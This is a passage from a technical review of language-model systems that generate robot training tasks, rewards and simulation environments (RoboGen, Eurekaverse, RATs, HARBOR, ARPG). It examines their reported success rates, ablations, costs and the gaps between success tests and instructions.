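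RoboGen's best-known figure, a success rate of 0.774, measures how reliably the system learns a task whose supervision is correct, not what share of the tasks it generates are sound. The researchers took 69 tasks with correct supervision, ran the learning process several times on each, and had a person watch videos of the results. The figure is the average share of a task's runs that succeeded.

The 69 tasks included 50 with doors, lids, knobs and similar moving parts. The average success rate on those 50 was 74.5%, and only one, opening a dispenser's lid, failed in every run. But nearly all of the 50 have two to four steps, while the full list includes rinsing a plate (eight steps) and dropping toilet paper into a toilet (ten). Short tasks should succeed more often, because a robot has to complete every step. If each step succeeded 85% of the time, a two-step task would succeed 72% of the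 time and an eight-step task 27%.

RoboGen has no automatic success criterion. Its software picks the best end state by reward, so a faulty reward goes unnoticed until a person checks the result. In one of the six reward failures, the task was to fold a chair, but GPT-4 mixed up the joint angles and rewarded unfolding it. The software would have kept the most unfolded chair as the best result. Wang and colleagues say that checking skills at scale is an open problem.

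A person judging runs from video can also make mistakes. One generated task asks a legged robot to jump higher than five metres, and every run was counted as a success. Either the simulated robot is far stronger than any real robot of its kind, or the person judging was lenient about the height. The pipeline doesn't require tasks to be possible outside the simulator.

RoboGen also proposes some tasks more than once. At least eight names appear twice on the list of 155, including opening a kettle's lid and closing a window. Two entries for changing a lamp's direction have the same description word for word. The repeats may still be of some use if they involve different 3D models.

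RoboGen measures variety mainly by comparing task descriptions. It uses Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of a set of texts overlaps, so a lower score means more variety. Its 106 tasks scored 0.284, while four human-designed benchmarks scored between 0.299 and 0.674. Pictures of RoboGen's scenes were also more varied. Neither measure shows whether the robot has to move differently, and a large share of the tasks consist of opening, closing or turning something.

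### Eurekaverse: terrain that follows the robot's progress

RoboGen proposes tasks without regard to what the robot can already do. *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposals on what the robot can already do, but only for parkour. A Unitree Go1, the small four-legged robot also used in DrEureka, has to cross gaps, boxes, ramps and stairs it has not seen before. GPT-4o writes only the terrain, and the reward, which people wrote, never changes.

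Each terrain is a Python function that takes a difficulty between 0 and 1. It returns a grid of heights for a course 12 metres long and 4 metres wide, and eight goals that the robot must reach in order. Liang and colleagues define the generator as a function that takes the current policy and returns the next terrains. The generator is meant to produce a sequence of terrains that trains the policy to get the highest total return on courses it never trained on.

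A run has five rounds, which work as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 80 terrain functions, in eight sets of ten.
2. PPO trains eight policies, one on each set. Within a terrain, a simulated robot moves up to harder versions as it reaches more goals and back down if it reaches too few.
3. The software tests all eight policies on every terrain generated so far and ranks them.
4. GPT-4o receives the ten terrains that the best policy trained on, with statistics such as the number of goals reached, and writes eight variations of each.
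5. The next eight policies start from the winner, or sometimes from the runner-up, and train on the new terrains.

Under the rule in the step 4 prompt, GPT-4o should make a terrain harder if the policy reached more than 80% of its goals and easier if the policy reached fewer than 20%. In between, it should keep the difficulty and change the obstacles. The prompt also includes one-line descriptions of earlier terrains and an instruction to create something different.

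### Parkour in simulation and on the real robot

The simulated test had 20 obstacle courses at ten difficulties each, none of which GPT-4o had seen. Policies trained with Eurekaverse reached, on average, nearly two more of the eight goals than policies trained on courses that people designed for an earlier parkour project. They did almost as well as a policy trained directly on the test courses. A policy trained on randomly placed boxes and ramps never improved its test performance.

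Liang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to find out what produced the gain. Policies did worse when they trained only on the first round's terrains or only on the last round's, which were too hard for an untrained policy. They also did worse when they trained on a large, varied set of terrains that wasn't adjusted to the robot's progress. When GPT-4o always made the terrain harder and received no statistics, the policy improved for the first few rounds and then declined. The terrains therefore had to fit what the current policy could do, and having many of them or making them steadily harder was not enough.

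The researchers had access to these tests while developing the method, although GPT-4o did not. An earlier version of the method reused good terrains from past rounds, but the researchers dropped this after further experiments showed that tuning the difficulty settings made it unnecessary. Choices like that can unintentionally fit a method to its benchmark, which makes the trials on the real robot more important.

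The first policy relied on exact terrain heights, which only a simulator can provide, so for those trials the team trained a second policy to imitate it using images from a forward-facing depth camera. The Go1 then jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres, more than its own length, climbed boxes over 50 centimetres high, walked up a 30-degree ramp and climbed a whole staircase. In ten trials at each difficulty, it generally did better than a policy trained on the human-designed courses. It also completed four mixed courses that the team built after training, one of which included walking across a yoga ball.

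The policy trained on the human courses often tripped the motors' power protection. It also damaged the robot on the ramp, so the team stopped those trials early. The comparison may be a little unfair to the human designers because their project used a stronger robot, the Unitree A1, whose motors produce about 40% more torque than the Go1's. Courses that suit the A1 may teach the Go1 to overload its motors.

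One full run cost about $15 in model calls and took around 24 hours on eight A6000 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Most of the expense therefore comes from training 40 policies to find out which tasks are useful, rather than from writing the tasks.

### A terrain program that does not match its description

Before training, the software runs each terrain function and checks that no point is higher than 3 metres and that the height differs between goals by no more than 0.8 metres, twice the robot's standing height. A little over half of GPT-4o's terrains passed. Common errors included mixing up units and writing past the edge of the grid.

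An example program printed in the paper appears to contain an error of this kind. According to its description, the program builds ramps for the robot to climb and descend. It lays seven of them end to end after two metres of flat ground. Each ramp is one metre long at the easiest setting and three metres at the hardest, so the hardest version needs 23 metres, but the course is only 12 metres long. As printed, the function would crash at any difficulty above about 0.2.

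Running the code catches that mistake, but neither check would catch another mistake in the same program. The code lowers each downward ramp by its full height, so the robot reaches the top of one ramp and finds a drop of up to half a metre where the next should begin. A robot might still learn something useful from this terrain, but it would practise drops and steps as well as slopes. Later prompts would then include the description as a record of what the robot had practised.

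### RATs: practice before anyone sets a task

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a team of agents called RATs (Robotics Agent Teams) choose the tasks. RATs learns by adding skills to a library. Each skill is a Python function that calls existing routines for recognising objects, planning grasps and moving the arm, so RATs trains no neural policies and uses no reward function or reinforcement learning. When a person later gives the robot a task, a language model writes a new program for it and can use the skills in the library.

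Three teams of agents share the work during the practice period, called play. The proposer team suggests several tasks for the current scene and picks one. The execution team plans the task, writes the program, runs it, and checks both the individual steps and the overall result. If the attempt fails, one agent diagnoses the cause and the team tries again, up to a limit. The memory team turns successful code into reusable functions and failures into short written lessons.

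A new function starts as experimental. It becomes verified if it has a success rate of at least 50% after three or more uses, and the system hides it from the planner if it has a success rate of 20% or less after ten or more. After 50 rounds of play in MolmoSpaces, a simulator of household scenes, the library held 27 learned functions. Later tests used 14 of them.

The proposer team chooses the task with the highest value of

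novelty × 4r(1 − r)

Novelty is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over the object-skill pairs in the task, where n is the number of earlier attempts at that pair. The other factor is 4r(1 − r), where r is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. It is 1 when r is one half and 0 when success is certain or impossible, so it favours tasks whose outcome is hard to predict.

In one recorded round, the candidates included closing a drawer, pulling it further open, putting a cloth inside it and lifting a tissue box. All were new, so each had a novelty of 1. The lifting skill had worked in five of 12 uses, which gave a cautious estimate of 0.19 for r and a score of 0.62 for lifting the tissue box. Closing the drawer and pulling it further open each had an r of 0.9 and scored 0.36, and the cloth task scored 0.19. The team chose the tissue box and failed in all four attempts. It then drafted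 a function for centring the grip, which it could try later.

The same example also shows how the estimate can overrate a skill, which leads the proposer to propose less practice on it. Opening the drawer looked nearly mastered partly because the calculation counted the command that opens the robot's gripper, which has little to do with opening drawers. In the later tests, opening things had the lowest success rate of the four kinds of task, at 20%.

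### What play added

The main test consisted of ten attempts at each of 60 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. Play took place in the same simulator but did not include these tasks. RATs succeeded in 43.8% of attempts, compared with 23.2% for the baseline, CaP-Agent0, a single coding agent with only the basic routines.

That gain of 20.6 points includes more than the effect of play, because the RATs execution team also plans, checks and retries better than the baseline does. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects, giving the RATs execution team five attempts per task instead of ten:

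| System at test time | No play | Random tasks | Tasks chosen by the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| RATs execution team | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

Play with chosen tasks added about nine points for the baseline and eight for the full system, while the better execution team added 13 points without any play. Practising random tasks helped very little, so the choice of task seems to matter here as it did in Eurekaverse. The evidence for this is weaker in the bottom row than in the top row, because the bottom row's gap between random and chosen tasks is six points on 300 attempts each, which could plausibly be chance.

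Play uses extra tokens, the units of text that models read and write, so a fair comparison should let the baseline use as many in total. Fifty rounds of play used about 30 million tokens, or 0.5 million for each of the 60 test tasks, on top of the 1.6 million per task that CaP-Agent0 already used. The researchers raised the baseline's limit from 10 turns to 15, which slightly favors the baseline, and its success rate rose to 26.0%. This is still about six points below the same agent with the play-learned library and the original limit. In a ten-round sample, proposing tasks took only 2% of the tokens, while diagnosing failures took 40%.

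The learned functions did not always help. In MolmoSpaces, play raised the full system's average from 32.8% to 38.0%, but its success at picking up objects fell from 45% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues warn that performance can suffer when the agent retrieves a skill that doesn't fit the task.

The researchers also gave the LIBERO-PRO library to CaP-Agent0 in RoboSuite, a simulator the agents had never practised in, and average success rose from 40.3% to 49.1%. The largest gain was in lifting an object with two arms, which rose from 5 to 17 successes in 50 attempts even though the practice robot had only one arm. In the example they examined, the model's new program never called the stored functions but copied their approach, such as working out a grip from the positions of a handle and the object's centre. This is one advantage of storing skills as readable code, since a neural policy trained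 on one arm would be much harder to reuse this way.

On a real robot, the same library raised successes on two simple cube tasks from 24 to 31 out of 80 attempts, a difference too small to rule out luck. The MolmoSpaces library had a clearer effect on two other tasks, swapping cubes and closing a drawer. It raised successes from two to 15 out of 60 attempts, though the robot still failed three-quarters of the time.

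### Checking that a task can be done

A generated task can waste training time if it is trivial, impossible or a near copy of an earlier one. RoboGen's trouble with joint angles could make a task trivial or impossible. For example, if GPT-4 misreads which angle means open, a window the robot is supposed to close may start out closed.

RATs has the most thorough scene checks of the three systems. For LIBERO-PRO, an agent writes each task in a formal language that lists the objects, their starting places and the goal. Software checks that everything in the file exists and matches the proposal, and allows one repair. It then loads the scene from two random starting points and checks that it renders, every object is present, the goal test runs without an error and no objects severely overlap. In MolmoSpaces, the proposer sees only objects that are visible and within reach.

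These checks show that the scene works, but not that the robot can do the task. They also don't run the goal test before the robot moves, which would expose tasks that are already complete. Impossible tasks are harder to detect, because a robot that fails four times may just lack the skill. Only a successful attempt directly proves that a task is possible. Until there is one, the systems rely on rough limits, such as Eurekaverse's cap on height differences. HARBOR requires environments to pass stricter checks before training starts.

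Eurekaverse and RATs also use the robot's earlier results to correct for difficulty. If the robot reaches almost no goals on a terrain, Eurekaverse makes that terrain easier in the next round. RATs lowers the score of tasks that closely resemble recent failures. Both methods need an accurate count of successes, so they depend on the test that defines success.

### When the test does not match the instruction

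In one of the RATs task files, the instruction is to pick up some butter and put it on a plate, and the test checks whether the butter is on the plate, so the two agree. If the test also required the plate to stay in its starting place, a robot that nudged the plate while setting the butter down would fail despite following the instruction. If the test required only that the butter touch the plate, a robot could pass by leaning the butter against the rim.

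Mismatches like these seem to be fairly common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents that work on physical tasks, cites an analysis from OpenRUA, a system in which an agent controls a robot by writing programs. In about a quarter of the failed episodes analysed, the test either contradicted the instruction or included a condition missing from it.

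The share of tasks with bad tests could be much lower than a quarter, because bad tests cause failures and are therefore overrepresented among them. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 have a test that no correct attempt can pass, and the robot fails 14 of the other 95 for ordinary reasons. Bad tests then account for 5 of the 19 failures, or 26%. But an analysis of failures cannot find tests that are too lenient, because attempts that wrongly pass count as successes.

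When a system learns from its own tasks, tests that are too lenient are probably more harmful than tests that are too strict. An overly strict test wastes attempts and may lead the agents to change code that already worked, but a lenient one lets bad code into the library, where RATs can mark it as verified after it passes similar tests twice more. When a task has no formal test, RATs may rely on a vision-language model's judgement of the images, which adds errors of its own. The held-out results largely avoid the problem because the benchmarks supply the tasks and RATs does not write the tests used to grade it.

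## HARBOR: a staged team that writes the task, the reward and the training code

*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that starts from a simulator's source code and a paragraph about the task. The agents install the software, write the task and its reward, connect a learning algorithm and train a policy. RoboGen and Eurekaverse, by contrast, generate tasks for simulators and training programs that people have already set up.

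Each step in this chain depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake wastes later work. If the code that moves the arm is wrong, an agent that sees only that training failed may spend hours rewriting a reward that was fine. HARBOR therefore splits the work into stages and tests the output of each stage before starting the next.

### Five parts and six stages

HARBOR is a harness, the software around the agents that gives them tools, stores their files and decides when work may proceed. It has five parts:

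- Agents are separate sessions of a language model. Each works on one stage and returns a short summary to a main agent, which plans the whole job.
- Commands are operations that the agents can call, from starting one training run to running a whole loop of reward revisions.
- Stored files hold the code, settings, logs, videos and trained policies. Agents pass work to each other through these files.
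- Gates are executable checks that a stage must pass before the next one starts.
- Reusable knowledge consists of templates, scripts, reference notes, rules of thumb written by people, and lessons from earlier runs.

Separate sessions save money by keeping transcripts short, since a language model rereads its transcript at every turn. Li and colleagues also found that overly long transcripts led to worse edits late in the job.

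The table lists the six stages and the main checks in each gate.

| Stage | What the agent writes | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency setup | Installation script | The simulator's code loads and the software finds the graphics processor |
| Task generation | Scene, resets, success test, actions, observations | The task runs, actions move the robot as commanded, reset values match the simulator, and a forced ending ends the episode |
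| Reward generation | Reward terms and the rule that combines them | The reward is finite, the terms combine to the total at every step, and after tuning the policy reaches a target success rate |
| Algorithm integration | Training, evaluation and video scripts | A short training run works, saves its measurements and produces a video in which the robot moves |
| Domain randomization | Ranges for physical properties and sensor noise | Each property changes by the sampled amount, and changes again after a reset |
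| Algorithm tuning | Learning settings | Each trial runs, and the tuned settings beat the defaults |

A seventh agent surveys the simulator beforehand and writes notes on how its existing tasks work.

When a gate fails, the stage's agent receives the name of the failed check, the error message and the observed values, and tries to fix the problem. After a fixed number of attempts, HARBOR marks the stage as unresolved and the main agent asks the user to step in. Users can also inspect the files at any gate, correct them and resume from there. The gates are written in structured ordinary language, so users can read and change them.

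### From a request to a trained policy

The request for cube stacking is one paragraph long and includes the locations of the simulator's code and the robot model. It describes three cubes with 4.5 cm sides, arranged in a triangle on a table, and a Franka robot arm at one corner. The arm should put the nearest cube on the middle one and then add the remaining cube to the tower. The task succeeds if all three cubes are stably stacked and none of them touches the robot, so the arm can't succeed by holding a wobbly tower together with its gripper.

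The task agent looks for similar tasks in the stored knowledge, then builds the new task in steps: the scene, the starting and ending conditions, the actions and the observations. Each step has its own checks. The agent leaves a placeholder for the reward so that the task can run before the reward is written.

Each action in this kind of task is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation. The action gate sends random actions and checks whether the software sets the right target for each one and whether the gripper reaches it. Suppose the gripper is 20 cm above the table and the action is to rise by 1 cm. The target should be 21 cm, so if the software sets 19 cm, the action code is wrong. If the target is right but the gripper stops at 20.3 cm, the fault is in the controller, the simulated physics or the calculation that turns a gripper position into joint angles.

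Training alone might never expose the wrong sign, because a learning algorithm can adapt to an arm that always moves down when the command is up. The policy may then succeed in simulation, but it would fail on a real arm that moves in the commanded direction.

HARBOR's agent then wrote a staged reward for stacking three cubes, in which the terms for each stage switch on only after the arm has completed the stage before. The task takes two rounds of reaching, grasping, lifting, placing and releasing, and if every term were active from the start, the reward could lead the arm towards the third cube before the second is in place. Staging does not by itself prevent the hovering problem, because the arm may still get more reward for holding a cube over the tower than for letting go.

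Finally, the remaining agents connect a learning algorithm and train the policy. The result is a set of files that a person can use to rerun the process, including the task code, settings, logs and videos of the robot.

### Parallel reward trials and notes from past runs

A reward rarely works the first time, so HARBOR tries several revisions at once. The main agent keeps a history of every change and its outcome, and assigns different changes to sub-agents (four by default in the profiling tests). Each sub-agent works in its own folder so that the trials don't overwrite each other's files. It edits the reward, trains a policy, and examines the logs and a video of the result. The main agent then compares the sub-agents' reports and decides what to try next.

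After each round, the main agent also writes down patterns it found across the trials, such as reward terms that helped, settings that made training unstable and common ways to fail. HARBOR labels these notes by simulator, task and algorithm, and retrieves the relevant ones before the next round. When the stage ends, the notes go into a permanent store for later projects.

Li and colleagues tested this memory by having HARBOR design the stacking reward again in a separate run, and the time fell from four hours to 30 minutes. This shows that HARBOR can repeat a success much faster than it first achieved it. The result is weaker evidence about new tasks, for which the notes may be only partly relevant. A mistaken lesson from a lucky trial would also carry over just as easily as a correct one.

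### Results in four simulators and on real robots

The main experiment used four tasks: stacking cubes, putting a cube in a drawer and closing it, lifting a box with two arms, and grasping an object with a many-jointed robot hand. HARBOR built each task in four simulators (IsaacLab, ManiSkill, Genesis and MJLab). For each of the 16 combinations of task and simulator, Li and colleagues trained with five random seeds and ran 4,096 rollouts per seed, or 20,480 per combination. They then tested each combination's policy in ten trials on a real robot. In the table, the percentage is the success rate in simulation and the second figure is the number of successes in the ten real trials.

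| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 88.5%, 5 | 93.6%, 6 | 93.5%, 6 | 22.1%, 1 |
| Put cube in drawer | 93.9%, 6 | 64.8%, 4 | 78.1%, 4 | 12.2%, 0 |
| Lift box | 100%, 8 | 100%, 8 | 94.4%, 8 | 100%, 2 |
| Grasp with robot hand | 96.7%, 9 | 93.2%, 7 | 97.0%, 7 | 0%, 0 |

Outside MJLab, the policies succeeded 91% of the time on average in simulation and in 78 of 120 real trials (65%). That is a good result for tasks this varied, but the individual real-robot figures are rough, because a policy that succeeds in six of ten trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

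The MJLab policies did badly nearly everywhere, with three real successes in 40 trials. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to HARBOR's difficulty finding physics settings that gave stable control of the robot. The random-action check is meant to catch control faults, but these tasks still reached training. A controller can follow small commands in free space and still become unstable when fingers press on an object, which may be what happened with the robot hand.

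Box lifting is more worrying. The policies from IsaacLab, ManiSkill and MJLab all scored 100% in simulation, but the first two each succeeded in eight of ten real trials and the MJLab policy in only two. More simulated rollouts would not have revealed this difference, because they measure success within the simulator's physics more precisely without testing whether that physics is right.

Comparing simulators is also difficult because the requests don't fully define success. The drawer has to be "largely closed" and the cubes "stably stacked", but the code needs a number for each. If an agent accepts a 3 cm drawer gap in one simulator and only 1 cm in another, it has set two different tasks. The box-lifting request is more exact because it gives a target height of 25 cm.

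Moving to real robots took a lot of human work. People recorded movements of the real robots, and HARBOR searched for the simulator settings that best reproduced them. It also used human feedback to set the ranges for domain randomization. The researchers built the interface to the robots and a vision system that tracked each object's position with a depth camera. HARBOR does not automate this work, whereas ENPIRE's agents write rewards and resets for real robots.

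### The comparison with Eureka and REvolve

Li and colleagues also compared HARBOR's reward design with Eureka and REvolve (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024). Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round. REvolve instead keeps a population of rewards, divided into several groups, and has a language model change one part of a reward or combine the best parts of two. A new reward survives if it scores at least as well as its group's average.

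In the original version of REvolve, people watch pairs of 30-to-40-second videos, choose the better behaviour and mark what was good or bad about it. The software turns their choices into scores using the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka's need for a metric creates a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good measure of driving, for example, could probably write a good reward for it.

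The comparison took place in IsaacLab. All three methods used Anthropic's Claude Opus, the same amount of time and the same task code, so only the reward differed. The success rates were:

| Task | HARBOR | Eureka | REvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 88.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Put cube in drawer | 93.9% | 0% | 36.3% |
| Lift box | 100% | 99.7% | 93.2% |
| Grasp with robot hand | 96.7% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

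All three methods worked on the two shorter tasks. On the drawer task, HARBOR and REvolve both detected that the arm was lifting the cube too low and hitting the drawer, but Eureka did not. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback about the robot's behaviour. Eureka's record of training would show that a lifting term had stopped rising, but not that the drawer was in the way.

The stacking result looks like the strongest evidence for HARBOR, but it is the hardest to interpret because HARBOR had human-written heuristics that helped it construct staged rewards, while Eureka and REvolve had to search from scratch. The heuristics would help when every early reward produces zero successes, since a method that ranks rewards by success then cannot tell which is better.

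A fairer test would give the same heuristics to all three methods, or to none. The experiment shows that HARBOR with human advice is better than the other two methods without it, but not how much of the gap comes from the staged agents, the gates or the parallel trials. The heuristics could plausibly account for most of the gap on stacking, since Eureka also did better when its search started from a human-written reward.

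The comparison is also less certain because Li and colleagues do not say who or what replaced REvolve's human raters, and because they matched the methods by time, which does not guarantee that each one trained the same number of policies. REvolve's lead over Eureka on the drawer task is consistent with its strong results in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which used an automated version of REvolve and matched the methods by amount of policy training. That paper did not test HARBOR, so HARBOR's lead still lacks an independent check.

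### What each part of the harness adds

Li and colleagues tested how much each part of HARBOR contributes on an easier task, pushing a cube in ManiSkill. They removed one part at a time, ran the whole process ten times without it, and counted successes at five stages, for a maximum of 50. The baseline was a single agent with no harness. The times and costs below are for one complete run.

| Version | All stages, of 50 | Reward, of 10 | Tuning, of 10 | Minutes | Cost |
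|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HARBOR | 48 | 9 | 9 | 44 | $71 |
| No separate sessions or parallel trials | 46 | 8 | 8 | 83 | $131 |
| No gates | 41 | 6 | 6 | 33 | $80 |
| No stored knowledge | 32 | 2 | 4 | 54 | $120 |
| Single agent, no harness | 29 | 3 | 5 | 186 | $182 |

Stored knowledge, in the form of templates, reference notes and heuristics, made by far the biggest difference. Without it, HARBOR produced a working reward in two of ten runs, no better than the single agent's three. The gates and parallel trials therefore did little for reward design on their own. They seem to have helped connect the learning algorithm, which HARBOR without stored knowledge did successfully eight times and the single agent three times.

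If HARBOR needs its stored knowledge to write a reward for pushing one cube, it very likely needed that knowledge to write one for stacking three. But the ablation removed all of the knowledge at once, so it does not show how much the human advice and the code templates each contributed.

Without the gates, the reward and tuning stages each succeeded in three fewer of the ten runs. A drop of that size in one stage could be chance, but the same drop in both is more convincing. In the version without gates, a program that should have produced a video also finished without an error message but wrote no frames. A gate that checks the video finds this fault immediately. The stage was still counted as a success in all ten runs, so even the score of 41 is somewhat too high.

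The evidence that parallel work saves time and money is weaker than it looks in the table. Versions without parallel work run their reward and tuning trials one after another, and Li and colleagues multiplied the time and cost of those stages by four. Without that multiplication, the version lacking separate sessions takes about 46 minutes and costs $69, almost the same as full HARBOR, but runs only a quarter as many trials. Whether HARBOR is cheaper therefore depends on whether the job needs the extra trials. The costs are estimates, which the researchers advise reading as ratios.

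HARBOR also tuned three standard learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, on 12 existing tasks, four from each of three benchmarks. It matched or beat the default settings on 11 of them. The area under the learning curve, which is larger when a policy learns sooner or ends up with a higher return, rose by an average of about 1,300% on the four IsaacLab tasks. Most of that average comes from a cube-lifting task on which the default settings scored slightly below zero, so the percentage gain there means very little. Without that task, the average is about 325%. HARBOR could choose settings that took up to twice as long to train, and the SAC and TD3 defaults came from an earlier project and may not have suited these tasks.

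### What people supplied and what the gates leave open

People supplied the simulators, the 3D models of the robots and objects, the description of the desired behaviour and the definition of success. They also wrote the heuristics that the rewards drew on and recorded the real robots' movements. The agents wrote nearly all the task-specific code, much more than GPT-4 wrote in Eureka. Li and colleagues expect HARBOR to need many repairs or fail outright on unfamiliar kinds of task, where the stored knowledge is of little help.

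They also concede that passing the gates does not prove "semantic correctness", meaning that the task in the code is the one the user asked for. For example, a user might specify the order of the cubes in a stack, but the success test might check only that the cubes rest at three different heights and that none touches the robot. The test would then accept a tower in the wrong order. The task would still reset properly, the arm would still follow commands and the reward terms would still add up. A policy could pass every gate, including the target success rate, because that rate comes from the same faulty test.

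*When the World Is the Test Suite* separates three things that such checks can test: whether the generated world runs, whether a robot can complete the task, and whether completing it means what people intended. HARBOR's early gates test whether the world runs. A successful policy shows that a robot can pass the task's test, at least in simulation, but not that the test measures what people intended. The survey also warns that when one model writes both a task and its success check, as one agent does in HARBOR, the same misreading can affect both. A robot can also learn nothing from an environment that runs perfectly, as happened in the ARPG experiments.

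One response is to have other agents look for faults. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had one agent build each simulation and four others inspect the code, repeat its tests and report problems over three rounds. One inspector tried to break the simulation using only commands a robot could legally send. That inspector found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*. Six more agents audited each task, checking among other things that it was solvable and that its reward was correct.

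These audits are stricter than HARBOR's gates, and some rely on outside evidence. In a wine-pouring simulation, for example, the bottle has to empty at a rate that matches measurements of a real one. Such evidence can show whether the physics is right, but not what an instruction means. The builder and the inspectors all run on the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, so they may misread an instruction in the same way.

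Even with the audits, it is hard to confirm that a task can be done. Aggarwal and Welleck ask for demonstrations in which artificial forces may help the robot, for instance to show that a hand can hold a marker and remove its cap. Such a demonstration proves that the separate interactions are possible, but not that a robot could do the whole task unaided. The best models failed all 25 test tasks, and those failures alone are not enough to distinguish difficult tasks from impossible ones.

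### A stronger check when a reference exists

Checking that an environment's code does what was intended is much easier when a trusted version already exists. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a coding agent rewrite environments in faster code and compared each new version with its reference. For any random seed and sequence of actions, both versions should give the same observations, rewards and episode endings at every step. For simulated physics, they allowed small numerical differences.

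Nobody can test every possible sequence, so they used four levels of checks:

1. Test each component separately.
2. Test how the components work together.
3. Run 100 full episodes in both versions with the same seeds and actions, and compare every step.
4. Train policies in each version and evaluate them in both.

The last level is useful because a trained policy reaches situations that random actions rarely produce, such as the ways a running robot hits the ground.

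The work supports HARBOR's practice of checking parts before the whole. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, the agent had not produced a correct version after 42 attempts when it could compare only full episodes. These showed that the runner's motion was wrong but not why. With all the levels of testing, the agent finished in five attempts, because tests of individual components exposed errors such as a force with the wrong sign. Each method was run only once. In the largest translation, a simulator of Pokémon battles, component tests caught 68% of the bugs, interaction tests 24% and full episodes 8%.

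Model costs for the checks ranged from five cents for the game Pong to about $6 for the Pokémon simulator, a figure extrapolated from part of the work.

Karten and colleagues report that all five environments passed the policy test, but the evidence for HalfCheetah, the one most like a robot task, is weak. They counted its new and reference versions as equivalent if the average return differed by less than 100. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference, a difference of 107, which is too large to establish equivalence within that margin. Policies trained in the reference averaged about 1,390 in both, but returns varied so much between seeds that their advantage may be due to chance.

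The Pokémon results show another limit of the test. Policies trained in the fast version won 40.6% of their battles, compared with 31.3% for policies trained in the reference, but each group's win rate was the same in both versions. This shows that the two versions score a given policy alike, which is what the test checks, but it does not establish that training in them produces equally good policies.

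A weak policy may also never reach the situations where two versions differ, so Karten and colleagues recommend repeating the test as policies improve. The reference must also be correct, because if the original success test counts a cube batted into the air as lifted, a perfect translation will count it too.

HARBOR usually has no reference to check a task against, because the user is asking for a task that doesn't exist yet. Comparing its versions of a task in different simulators could still catch some errors. For example, running the IsaacLab box-lifting policy in MJLab might have exposed the difference in physics before anyone used a real robot. A low score would not show which simulator was wrong, and if the agents had misread the request the same way in all four versions, the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

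## ARPG: environments that run but do not teach the robot

A robot can train in a simulated environment that resets properly, responds to commands and returns a reward at every step, and still not learn the task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models write the environment. In ten attempts to write an environment for a walking humanoid, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced nine that ran but none that trained a policy to pass the walking test.

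HARBOR's early gates would probably pass many such environments, because the code works. According to the ARPG paper, the robot doesn't learn in them because the parts of the task do not fit together. For example, the reward may depend on a quantity the robot can't observe, or an episode may end before the robot can recover from a stumble. ARPG is a team of agents that write out the whole MDP, one part at a time, before writing any simulator code.

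### Writing the MDP in order

The user supplies a description of the task and a file describing a robot that the simulator already supports. One agent picks out the numbers in the description, and another summarises the robot file in ordinary language. Five more agents then work in a fixed order, each building on the earlier files. In the paper's main example, a humanoid has to walk forward without falling:

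| Agent | What it writes for the humanoid |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Episodes last 16 seconds, the policy acts 60 times a second, forward is the simulator's +X direction, and a base height below 0.6 m is a fall |
| Robot summary | The joints, the commands they accept and their physical limits |
| Objective | Walk forward, stay upright, face forward, and avoid drifting sideways |
| Variables | Joint angles and speeds, base height, heading error, uprightness, forward and sideways speed, foot contacts |
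| Constraints | Limits on the joint commands, and the rule that an episode ends on a fall or at the time limit |
| Mathematical form | The objective and constraints as equations |
| State, action, reward | The complete MDP |

The last agent's reward is

r = v − λ₁|θ| − λ₂(1 − u) − λ₃(|y| + |v_y|) − λ₄f

Here v is forward speed, θ is the heading error, u is uprightness (1 when the robot is vertical), y and v_y are sideways position and speed, and f is 1 after a fall and 0 otherwise. The λs are weights.

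The order matters because each file limits what the next can contain. The reward can penalise heading error only if the variables file includes it, and that file includes it because the objective includes facing forward. An agent that wrote the reward without seeing those files would have to guess which quantities exist. But early mistakes can also spread. If the first agent took +Y to be forward, every later file could repeat the mistake and the robot would learn to walk sideways.

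Once the MDP is complete, other agents turn it into modules for the Isaac Lab simulator in three batches. The first covers the scene and learning settings, the second covers actions, observations, resets and episode endings, and the third covers the reward. A coding agent then assembles the modules. If the program crashes, the coding agent works out which module caused the error and sends the error to the agent that wrote that module.

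Little of this is specific to robots. *A-LAMP* (2025) describes an earlier framework with similar agents for constraints, mathematical form and reward, and applies it to scheduling users on a wireless network. ARPG also set up a problem of scheduling battery use and electricity purchases from the grid. Its trained policy had an annual cost within 1% of that of an expert-designed policy.

### A check that depends on an agent's doubts

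Each of the seven agents rates its confidence in its own file from 0 to 1. If the rating falls below a threshold, an error-correction agent goes through a checklist for that type of file. For the parameters file, the checklist covers missing values, inconsistent units and contradictions. The error-correction agent describes any fault it finds, and the original agent rewrites the file, up to a fixed number of times. Rewriting a file doesn't change the earlier files it depends on, which ARPG has already accepted.

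Je-Gal and colleagues audited 50 attempts at the humanoid task, involving 350 files. Low confidence triggered a check on 60 of the files, each against seven items, for 420 items in total. The files met 216 items before correction and 316 afterwards. The corrections fixed 130 of the 204 unmet items (64%) but broke 30 of the 216 that had been met (14%). Only ten of the 60 files ended up meeting all seven items, and 16 had at least as many unmet items as before.

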